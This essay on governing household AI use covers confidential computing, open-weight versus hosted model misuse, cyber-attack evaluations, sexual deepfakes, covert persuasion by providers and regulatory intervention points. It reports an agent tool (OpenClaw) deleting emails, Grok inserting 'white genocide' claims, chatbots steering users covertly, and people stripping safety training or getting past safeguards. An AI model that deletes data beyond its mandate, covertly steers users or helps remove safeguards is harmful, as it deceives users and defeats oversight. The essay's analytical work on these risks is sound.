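Police need a reason to suspect a particular person before they can get a warrant to read that person's diary, but a provider's classifier examines everyone's chats without any such reason. Defenders of classifiers answer that a program which scores a message and then discards it has not read it as a person would. That seems right as long as the program really does discard the message. The objection to monitoring becomes much stronger once the provider stores the message, shows it to staff or sells it with the business.

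The diary argument therefore supports strict limits on who may read conversations and how long a provider may keep them. It is less convincing against automatic checks on answers that would help someone cause serious harm. The household's tax questions need little monitoring, whether by people or by automatic checks.

### Hosting that the provider cannot read

Confidential computing lets a company run a model without being able to read what users send, so people who want a powerful model and a private conversation do not necessarily have to buy a $5,000 graphics card.

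Confidential computing relies on a chip that seals off part of its work and encrypts the data there so that the rest of the machine can't read it. Before the user's device sends a request, the chip produces a signed statement that identifies exactly which software is running inside the sealed part. The device compares this with a published list of approved versions. If they match, it encrypts the request with a key that works only inside the sealed part. The model answers there, and the answer is encrypted before it leaves. Staff at the company running the model can see that a request arrived, how large it was and perhaps who paid for it, but not what it said.

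Apple introduced a version of this in 2024 for requests too hard for the model on an iPhone. It publishes the server software so outside researchers can check that it keeps no record of the requests. But in 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract secret keys from chips from several makers. The company that runs the server has that access, so users still have to trust it somewhat, though it could read their messages only by attacking its own machines.

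Under this arrangement, the provider hosts the model and can change it or switch it off for everyone, but the provider knows hardly more about any single request than if the model were on the user's laptop. Conversely, a family that runs its own model may let its computer copy every transcript to an online backup, which the backup company can read unless the family has encrypted it.

A provider can still put a classifier inside the sealed part. The classifier could block a request for a weapon without notifying anyone, or it could send the provider an alert along with the conversation that triggered it. Because the software is public, users could check which it does before typing anything. Such an alert might have flagged the Tumbler Ridge account. It would have been much less useful against the Russian campaign, where individual reports about wages and staffing broke no obvious rule and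 investigators learned what they meant by reading them together.

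## How the risk of misuse differs

Marginal risk is the harm that a tool adds to what people could already do without it. A landlord who wants to hide rent from the tax agency can already leave it off the return, so an AI model that helps with this adds almost no harm. A model that lets an untrained person break into a company's network could add a great deal. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) for judging open-weight models this way, by comparing them with what closed models and search engines already allow and accounting for existing defences.

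How much a user-run model adds to the risk of misuse depends on what it is compared with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 people in a country can break into small firms' networks without AI, 70 could with a hosted model despite its safeguards, and 120 could with a user-run model. The user-run model adds 70 attackers compared with having no AI, but only 50 if the hosted model is already available. If firms then fix the weaknesses that the new attackers rely on, the user-run model may add only a few.

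### The argument against user-run models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, argues in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that user-run models raise the risk of misuse because people can remove the safeguards, nobody can withdraw access, and nobody sees what people do with the model. It also lists benefits of open weights, such as private hosting and safety research.

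Some safeguards are part of the model, such as training it to decline harmful requests. Others, such as classifiers and account bans, work only while a company controls access to the model, so people who run it themselves can leave them out. AISI warns that people with the weights can often reverse the training easily too. Some models have little of this training to reverse. The safety nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on cyber attack tasks and on biology tasks that could help someone make a weapon. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

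Safeguards on hosted models also fail. In *path to astra*, OpenAI reports that its Astra model refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests that try to trick it into giving prohibited help with cyber attacks, up from 59 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5 percent still leaves openings for a persistent attacker. But OpenAI can also refuse more requests from accounts it considers risky and monitor them more widely, which no developer can do with a downloaded copy.

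Hosting reduces misuse only if the host tries to prevent it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe an experiment in which they used Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to build attacks on web browsers. None of the companies that hosted the model for them, including Z.ai, blocked the work.

Nobody can recall a downloaded copy of a model, but the most capable open-weight models need servers that most people would have to rent, and a server company can close an account if it learns of a crime. People can also get around bans from hosted models, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did by opening a second ChatGPT account. How much permanent access matters depends on the harm. A model that is good at exploiting this year's software flaws becomes less dangerous as people fix them, but a model that can make a convincing fake nude will still be able to do so in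 ten years.

Nobody else sees the requests people make to models they run themselves, but victims and their security staff may see the results. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre finds current AI attack tools noisy and easy to detect, but warns that later ones may be stealthier. With user-run models, a provider has no chance to notice a plan before there is a victim. The case for concern is therefore strongest for harms that victims cannot detect or defend against in time.

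### Cyber attacks and the open-weight lag

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, a task AISI thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI has since built a much harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

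According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs against Zero Energy, a network that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing. Its median time was 15.4 hours and its median cost was $168. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. AISI's chief executive said the organisation had expected the network to hold for much longer.

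Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A well-defended company might have caught it. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what an OpenAI customer could do. It better indicates what an attacker could do with an equally capable open-weight model, whose safeguards the attacker could remove.

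No open-weight model is known to have solved Zero Energy, so the lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time to prepare. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 16, 2026), Epoch AI's latest estimate of the lag in cyber abilities, reports that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI's estimates are similar. The newest comes from *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which tested the two models on three new simulated networks.

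| Estimate | Open-weight model | Comparable closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | The best of six to seven months earlier | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months from that model to the release of Kimi's weights |

If Epoch's estimate held, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, would arrive in about May or June 2027. It might also be cheaper to use. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model was less capable.

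Defenders can use the better closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have similar ones. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, say that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had similar models. This is Anthropic's own account, and Anthropic competes with Z.ai. But the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, also described a surge in repairs. He said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in one update, and that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system many servers use, had received more than a thousand fixes in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

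Finding flaws is of little use if people install the fixes too late. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw is. Ament and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users of its Firefox browser. The model turned them into working attacks on six successive versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 and in less than two days each. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of spending. The researchers advise software makers to keep fixes private until they can deliver them, and then deliver them faster. Customers have to act faster too, because a hospital that updates its computers twice a year would gain almost nothing from a six-month lag. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC urged organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours, according to KBY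 Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

Defenders would also lose the preparation time if attackers stole a closed model's weights or bought access through someone else's account. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that open-weight models had progressed so far that limiting access to Claude Mythos Preview no longer mattered. That seems too strong, since even a few months' delay lets defenders repair the most important systems first.

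*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. By November 24, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed their low cost largely to widely available attack software combined with either cheap open models or illegal resellers of hosted ones. Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August, but the NCSC did not single out any model, and its explanation covers hosted models too.

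The NCSC also said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools that gave them no new capability, and that standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. So far, the marginal risk comes mainly from attacks becoming faster, cheaper and more numerous. That can still be serious for a poorly secured small firm that attackers previously thought wasn't worth the effort.

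### Two sources of sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes are fake sexual images of real people. The lag hardly matters for them, because older image models are already good enough to make them, and the people pictured cannot protect themselves by installing an update. The images come mainly from hosted services and downloaded models.

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

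Governments could pressure the companies that run Grok. X restricted Grok's image replies to paying subscribers on January 9, 2026. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation of X on January 12. Two days later, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Reuters reporters could still get such images from the chatbot in early February, but Grok's public account was producing fewer of them.

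The downloadable models spread more slowly. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a University of Oxford study, found almost 35,000 models that people had adapted to depict particular individuals, mostly on the sharing site Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of the models, 96 percent depicted women, and the targets ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. The number of models rose sharply in August 2024, when Flux, a new open-weight image model, came out. Many of the models' descriptions indicated that they could make sexual images, but the images people made at home could not be counted.

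Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, after pressure from payment companies. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) cites an investigation suggesting that people then re-uploaded about 5,000 deepfake models to Hugging Face, a larger site for sharing models. If these were all among the 35,000 in the Oxford study, about one in seven of the models in that study reappeared there. The ban probably made such models harder for newcomers to find, but it didn't remove the copies people already had.

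| | Grok | Downloadable models |
|---|---|---|
| Known scale | About 3 million images in 11 days | Almost 15 million downloads since November 2022 |
| Who could restrict it | X and xAI | Each sharing site, for its own copies |
| Time until the main restriction | About two weeks after the surge began | About two and a half years after the downloads in the study began |
| What remained | Images that the chatbot still made for some users | Downloaded copies, and models on other sites |

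These figures do not show which source did more harm, because one download can produce no images or thousands. They do show that misuse can be worse on a hosted service until the provider restricts it. Users could make pictures with Grok without installing anything and publish them on a social network, so the provider's weak safeguards exposed a very large number of people within days. The companies were able to restrict it for everyone, but did so only after a public outcry.

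### Misuse by the provider

Providers can also misuse their own models. A company that hosts a model can use it to influence millions of people at once, or exploit what they have told the model. In May 2025 Grok began adding claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa to conversations about unrelated subjects, including baseball and sinus treatments. Users quickly noticed, but they might not notice if a chatbot occasionally favoured one side of an argument.

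*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this kind of covert persuasion. The researchers built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters from three American states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot looked for natural openings to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against the user's view.

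The table shows how far each method moved people towards the chatbot's side, with 95 percent ranges in brackets. A standard deviation measures how widely people's views vary.

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Overall attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Position on a $1,500 monthly payment, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

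The covert method had so little effect partly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people in that group. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home screen, but 40 percent of the group still never encountered the argument. If the whole effect came from the other 60 percent, covert persuasion moved them by about 0.06 standard deviations, a sixth as much as one open conversation did.

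That is reassuring about political subjects that people seldom discuss with a chatbot. But in an earlier test on the same service, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. Participants' views moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. A household choosing a tax program or savings account raises the subject itself, so covert steering may work better for selling things than for changing political views. Even a small effect could matter for a large provider, since one percentage point of 100 million users is a million people, although the experiment could not rule out an effect of zero on that measure.

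A provider could have a larger effect by arguing openly. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. But participants had agreed to those conversations, and a chatbot that kept starting political arguments would annoy its users and attract regulators' attention. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that there is no evidence so far of such persuasion working outside studies.

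Running a model at home reduces this risk mainly because the user controls the instructions and decides when the model changes. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 3,996 Americans in which models instructed to promote a conspiracy theory substantially increased belief in it. Telling the models to use only accurate information greatly reduced the effect. The provider of a hosted service can give its model either instruction without telling anyone. Running the model at home also keeps conversations away from a provider that might use them for advertising.

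The protection is incomplete because a developer can train a bias into the weights that users download. Researchers can at least look for such a bias, because the downloaded file does not change. User-run tools have other dangers, too. OpenClaw, for example, deleted emails and had malicious plugins. Such tools would also suit people running influence campaigns like those OpenAI caught, because no provider would be reading their reports.

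### Safeguards in the weights

One way developers can try to keep the most dangerous abilities out of a useful open-weight model is to remove dangerous material from its training data. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them without documents about dangerous biology. The filtered models knew much less about that subject and did as well as the others on unrelated tests. They also withstood up to 300 million tokens of further training meant to teach them the missing material, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could. Filtering increased the computing needed for training by less than 1 percent.

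The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone included it in the prompt, so an agent that can search the web might find some of what its model never learned. The experiment also used small models, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than 400 times as many parameters. Filtering would probably work less well against cyber attacks, because the same programming knowledge helps people write, repair and attack software.

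Safeguards that developers add after training have a weaker record. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined two of them in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). The inventors of both had reported strong resistance to tampering, but Qi and colleagues found that small changes to the tests could make the safeguards fail.

A developer can also estimate the marginal risk before releasing a model. In 2025 OpenAI trained its open-weight GPT-OSS model to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks, as a skilled misuser might. The resulting model was still less capable than OpenAI's closed o3 model, and at most slightly more capable in biology than open-weight models that people could already download. This is a sensible test, but it covers only the methods known at the time, and copies of the model will still exist when better methods appear.

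Safeguards in new models also don't affect models that are already released. When Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for its Stable Diffusion 2.0 image model in 2022, many users kept using the previous version. Filtering is therefore most useful against abilities that no open-weight model has yet. It came too late to keep open-weight models from producing sexual deepfakes, but it could still keep some dangerous biological knowledge out of the next generation of these models if their developers use it.

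## Where regulators can intervene

An intervention point is a person, firm or piece of equipment through which a regulator can stop, observe or set conditions on a use of AI. Only the developer can filter a model's training data, and only before releasing the weights, but regulators can act on many other parties, from chipmakers to the bank or tax office that receives what the AI produces. Most intervention points remain when a household replaces its accountant with a chatbot, though fewer remain if the household also runs the model itself.

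### From the chip to the harm

The table follows an AI model from the chip factory to the institutions it affects. The third column covers a household that does its own work with a hosted model, and the fourth covers one that runs an open-weight model on its own computer.

| Intervention point | What a rule can require | Household uses a hosted model | Household runs the model |
|---|---|---|---|
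| Chip maker | Licences for large or foreign sales, records of buyers | Works, by limiting what providers can buy | Works only on future models, since a home needs few chips |
| Cloud company | Identity checks, records, disconnection | Works if the provider rents its servers | Works only if the household rents a server |
| Model developer | Tests or approval before release, filtered training data | Works before and after release | Works only until release |
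| Provider | Refusals, logs, account bans, withdrawal of the model | Works | No provider |
| Site that distributes weights | Removal of files, checks on uploaders | Irrelevant | Slows new downloads but leaves existing copies |
| Device or operating system maker | Age checks, limits on apps, changes to built-in models | Works for apps | Works for built-in models, but hardly for those the user installs |
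| Payment firm | Refusal to handle payments | Works on paid services | Hardly works, because most weights are free |
| User | Penalties for harm, bans on having certain models | Works if someone notices | The same, with fewer records |
| Website or institution | Agent identification, proof of claims, human approval, better security | Works | Works |

The accountant, whose licence gave regulators a hold over this work, is not in the table, because the household no longer hires one.

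Restricting chips is a good way to control the training of large models, because training takes thousands of chips and few companies make them. It works poorly for controlling what a household does, because a graphics card performs much the same arithmetic for a tax return as for a break-in. Even a far simpler restriction failed. In 2021 Nvidia halved the speed at which a new gaming card could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, but then mistakenly released a test driver that lifted the limit. By May 2022 the mining company NiceHash had software that bypassed the limit completely.

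Sites that distribute weights can take files down, but users can pass copies to each other. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to researchers it approved. Someone posted the weights on a file-sharing network about a week later.

Operating systems reach more people than any AI company. A California law passed in 2025, due to take effect in January 2027, requires operating system makers to ask for a user's age during device setup and pass an age bracket to apps. That could keep a child out of a companion app, but it would do little about a model that an older sibling had installed on an open computer.

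A government can also ban possession of a model. The British government's Crime and Policing Bill of 2025 included an offence of possessing an AI model designed to make images of child sexual abuse, punishable by up to five years in prison. Such a law applies to a file already on someone's laptop, but the police need a reason to search the laptop, so the law works mainly as a deterrent and an extra charge against people they already suspect.

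### A taxonomy of controls at the point of use

Many rules for AI developers depend on how much computing they used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that such thresholds impose no duties for computing done when people use the model. This leaves a gap, because a model can make up for less training by trying a problem many times. In Ansari's example, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train into one model might need only 10²⁴, a tenth of the EU threshold, in another that works longer on each question.

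Ansari lists 20 ways to govern AI while it is running and sorts them into monitoring, verification and enforcement. One example is checking the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Ansari rates each method from 1 to 4, based on evidence from four companies. A rating of 1 means a major provider already uses the underlying technology, 2 means the technology needs two or three more years of work, 3 means it needs five to ten years, and 4 means nobody has built it. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating.

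Fifteen of the 20 received a 1. A second person independently rated seven of them, agreed on five, and was one point more cautious on the other two. That is reasonable agreement, though the sample is small.

The top rating means only that the technology exists. Ansari separately examined how well each method would resist developers, companies deploying a model, users, and people who retrain a model. The methods were robust only when the company running the model cooperated and the user had low or medium skill. None was adequate against a state running its own model. Retraining removed the safeguards inside a model, though controls on the surrounding platform could survive.

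The ratings also come from commercial providers, and Ansari treats models run at home as a limit on what they cover. In one of the study's four scenarios, the industry regulates itself, and providers might agree to keep logs or refuse certain requests. Such an agreement cannot bind a person who uses no provider. Ansari warns that rules aimed only at the big cloud companies would likewise leave open-weight models ungoverned. The finding that 15 of 20 methods are ready is therefore encouraging about chatbots, but gives little reassurance about models run offline on a laptop.

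### Two models withdrawn in one evening

A government can restrict access to an AI model through the company that provides it. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Khawam, the Commerce Department had told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export the models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States (*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

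Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government had given only verbal evidence of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known software flaws, and said other public models could find them too. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic had restored access to Fable 5 by July 1, after the government relaxed the controls (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

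The order took effect within hours because Anthropic ran the models. If Anthropic had published their weights in May, everyone who had downloaded them could have kept using them. American export rules have also mostly not restricted published weights. A January 2025 rule created an export category for some closed models but excluded models with public weights, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains. The Commerce Department abolished that category in November 2026.

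A power this fast is also easy to misuse. An executive order from earlier in June called for a voluntary framework for government access to new models before their release. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticises it for relying on broad executive discretion and seeking to bypass ordinary rulemaking. According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), the framework was still unpublished in October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. A developer would want to know whether its model is covered before deciding to release the weights, because it cannot undo the release.

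### Chips rented from abroad

In November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security acted much earlier in the chain. US rules already restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. The bureau says its new rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the restrictions this way (BIS, 2026).

Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller has needed a licence since November 19 if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies based in, or owned from, China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip from 2022,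 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Linked data centres count as one, which makes it harder to split a large order into small ones. Data centres that were already over the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or risk restrictions on future exports.

The rule does nothing about Kimi K3.1 Pro or any other model whose weights are already public. It could still slow the Chinese companies behind the best open-weight models, because they need many chips to train new ones. That would give defenders more time and push more households towards hosted AI.

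### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on advanced AI by December 4, 2026, none of which is law. Hashim and colleagues say all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that would evaluate advanced models and could block dangerous ones, and that none would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three proposals and would set no binding federal safety standards. Under both bills, independent organisations would test the models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before internal use. It would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities.

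These powers apply to developers. Any of the three could stop an American company from publishing dangerous weights if the regulator acted before release, but an order to the developer could not delete the copies people already had. The powers may also not cover people who modify a released model. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, concentrated on the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), so it was not aimed at someone retraining a downloaded model at home.

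Timing is another problem. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by about six or seven months in cyber abilities. If that continues, models as capable as today's best will be available to download almost a year before most of the act applies, even if Congress passes it tomorrow.

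Courts could narrow these powers further, because the First Amendment limits the government's ability to license speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code. The case for protecting model weights is weaker, since nobody can read billions of numbers as a programmer reads code. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled but recommends building speech protections into any licensing system. The Supreme Court has required such protections for films: censors must decide quickly and go to court to justify a ban. In *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that the Court's rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

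### Rules that end at the household door

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The developer can take the file off its own site, but it usually does not know who has already downloaded a copy, and those people have no duty to delete it.

The act also exempts households' personal, non-professional use of AI, and this exemption depends on the activity. An adult who uses a model to do the family's tax return is exempt, but would become a deployer by using the same model and laptop to screen job applicants for a small business.

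The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, similarly exempts "purely personal or household" activity, but companies that supply the means for it still have to comply. A chatbot's provider therefore has duties towards people whose details a household types in, such as a relative with an illness, but nobody has those duties if the household uses its own model.

EU judges have read the exemption narrowly. In 2003 they refused it to a Swedish woman who had put details of fellow church volunteers on a web page, because anyone could read the page. In 2014 they refused it to a Czech man whose home security camera also filmed the public street. The household that lets a room probably cannot rely on the exemption for its lodger's records, since letting is a commercial activity. It would then have to protect the lodger's bank details whether it uses an accountant, a chatbot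 or its own laptop. But a regulator is unlikely to find out how the household handles those details unless the lodger complains.

Both exemptions make sense because inspecting homes would be very intrusive and most home computer use harms nobody. The case for them weakens as home models gain the ability to hurt strangers. Criminal law still applies at home, but it mostly acts after someone has been hurt.

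### Licences for advice

Governments license lawyers, doctors and therapists largely because clients cannot judge an expert's work. People who act for themselves have no client to protect, and the law generally lets them risk doing the work badly. US federal law allows people to represent themselves in court, and nobody needs a medical licence to bandage their own hand.

A licensing law can stop a company from offering AI advice without stopping anyone from using AI to help themselves. Illinois passed such a law in August 2025. It bans companies from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional provides it, but it exempts self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling, but they may not let it communicate with clients as a therapist or make treatment decisions on its own.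 Fines run up to $10,000 per violation.

A company that advertises an AI therapist clearly breaks this law. It is less clear whether the law covers a general chatbot that talks to someone about a divorce, especially if its provider says that it offers no therapy. When a user downloads a model and tells it to "act as my therapist", no company has offered therapy.

Courts faced the same problem with ordinary software. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas ruled that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that produced wills and leases from the user's answers, amounted to practising law without a licence. Within months the state legislature changed the law to exempt software clearly labelled as no substitute for a lawyer. But in 2007 a federal appeals court held that the company behind a bankruptcy website had practised law in California, partly because its software chose which property customers should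 claim as exempt from creditors. A chatbot does something quite similar when it tells a household which tax allowance to claim, or a tenant which defence to raise.

In both cases the authorities acted against the seller and left customers free to write their own wills and fill in their own forms. That freedom made sense when customers relied on their own judgment. But someone who follows a chatbot's legal advice without understanding it depends on the chatbot much as a client depends on a lawyer. Governments could require providers to pass professional tests before selling such advice, but cautious providers might then refuse to answer legal questions, which would most hurt tenants who cannot afford a lawyer.

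### Controls at the receiving end

Some controls work no matter how a person reached a decision. A patient can use AI to conclude that an infection needs antibiotics, but usually still needs a prescription to get them. Tax agencies in many countries receive interest figures directly from banks, so they can catch a wrong figure whether an accountant, a chatbot or a model running on the taxpayer's own computer entered it.

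Websites often cannot tell an agent from a person, so *Building Responsible AI Agents*, by the lawyers Melcher, Culp and Harned, advises developers to make agents identify themselves, obey the instructions that sites publish for automated visitors, and keep a record of which terms the user accepted. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes verifiable credentials, which are digital statements that the recipient can check. A bank could issue a credential that lets an agent read a household's bank statements but not move the household's money.

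Anyone can build an agent that does not identify itself. If it works through the user's own browser and login, it may look just like the user. Requiring identification in exchange for better access is therefore more likely to work than requiring it of every agent. A bank might let identified agents download a year of statements at once and make everyone else click through them page by page. People who run their own agents could get this access too, as long as banks issue credentials to account holders and not only to large AI companies.

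Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, to keep its agents off Amazon's systems. Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop on a user's behalf. Amazon brought the case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that threatened Amazon's advertising. Jones Day (2026) reports that on March 9, 2026, a federal judge sided with Amazon and barred Perplexity from using agents on Amazon's systems, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court put that order on hold.

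On August 4 the appeals court threw out Amazon's injunction against Perplexity's AI shopping agent. The hacking law punishes a person who accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges decided that the assistant was a tool and the user was the person accessing Amazon. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the decision depended on how Perplexity's browser, Comet, works. Comet runs on the user's machine and sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about where to click. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. A court might therefore rule differently on an agent that browsed from its provider's own computers.

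The court left the ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case continues, since the ruling concerned only a preliminary order. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the decision may give AI developers some protection. Users benefit too, because the same reasoning would cover an agent whose model runs at home. But Amazon can still set terms of service, and shoppers who break them may lose their accounts, so in effect the ruling moves this intervention point from the AI company to the user.

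Courts can control AI-written documents more easily, because they decide which filings to accept. In 2023 a federal judge in Texas began requiring everyone who appeared before him, including people without lawyers, to certify that they had not used generative AI or that someone had checked its output. The judge could not see who had used AI, so the rule relied on people's honesty. The general federal rule on court papers is more reliable because it applies whatever software was used. Whoever signs a document certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its claims, and a judge can fine them for citing an invented case. A judge can also require someone who files abusively to ask permission before filing again. That would help an opponent facing 60 AI-written motions, even if the AI ran on a home computer.

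### Acting early or protecting the target

The argument for acting early in the chain is strongest for mistakes that nobody can undo, such as releasing the weights of a dangerous model. *Beyond the Binary* warns that existing rules are not equipped for that risk. Supervising a few chip makers and developers is also easier than supervising hundreds of millions of users, and early rules can prevent harms that someone would otherwise have to detect.

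Early rules also affect people who would never misuse a model. An essay in Just Security on banning software exports argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are. This would end open access but do little about misuse inside the United States. Another Just Security essay points out that most universities, start-ups and public-interest groups cannot afford to build an advanced model, and many cannot afford to rely entirely on closed ones. If American developers stopped releasing weights, many of these users would probably adopt Chinese models.

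The companies lobbying over open models have their own interests. Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on these models, after US officials raised the possibility of sanctions. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run them. Closed-model developers would gain from restrictions, since a household that cannot download a model has to rent one. Tech Policy Press opposes bans on open models but would not exempt their developers from reducing foreseeable risks, a middle position that seems reasonable.

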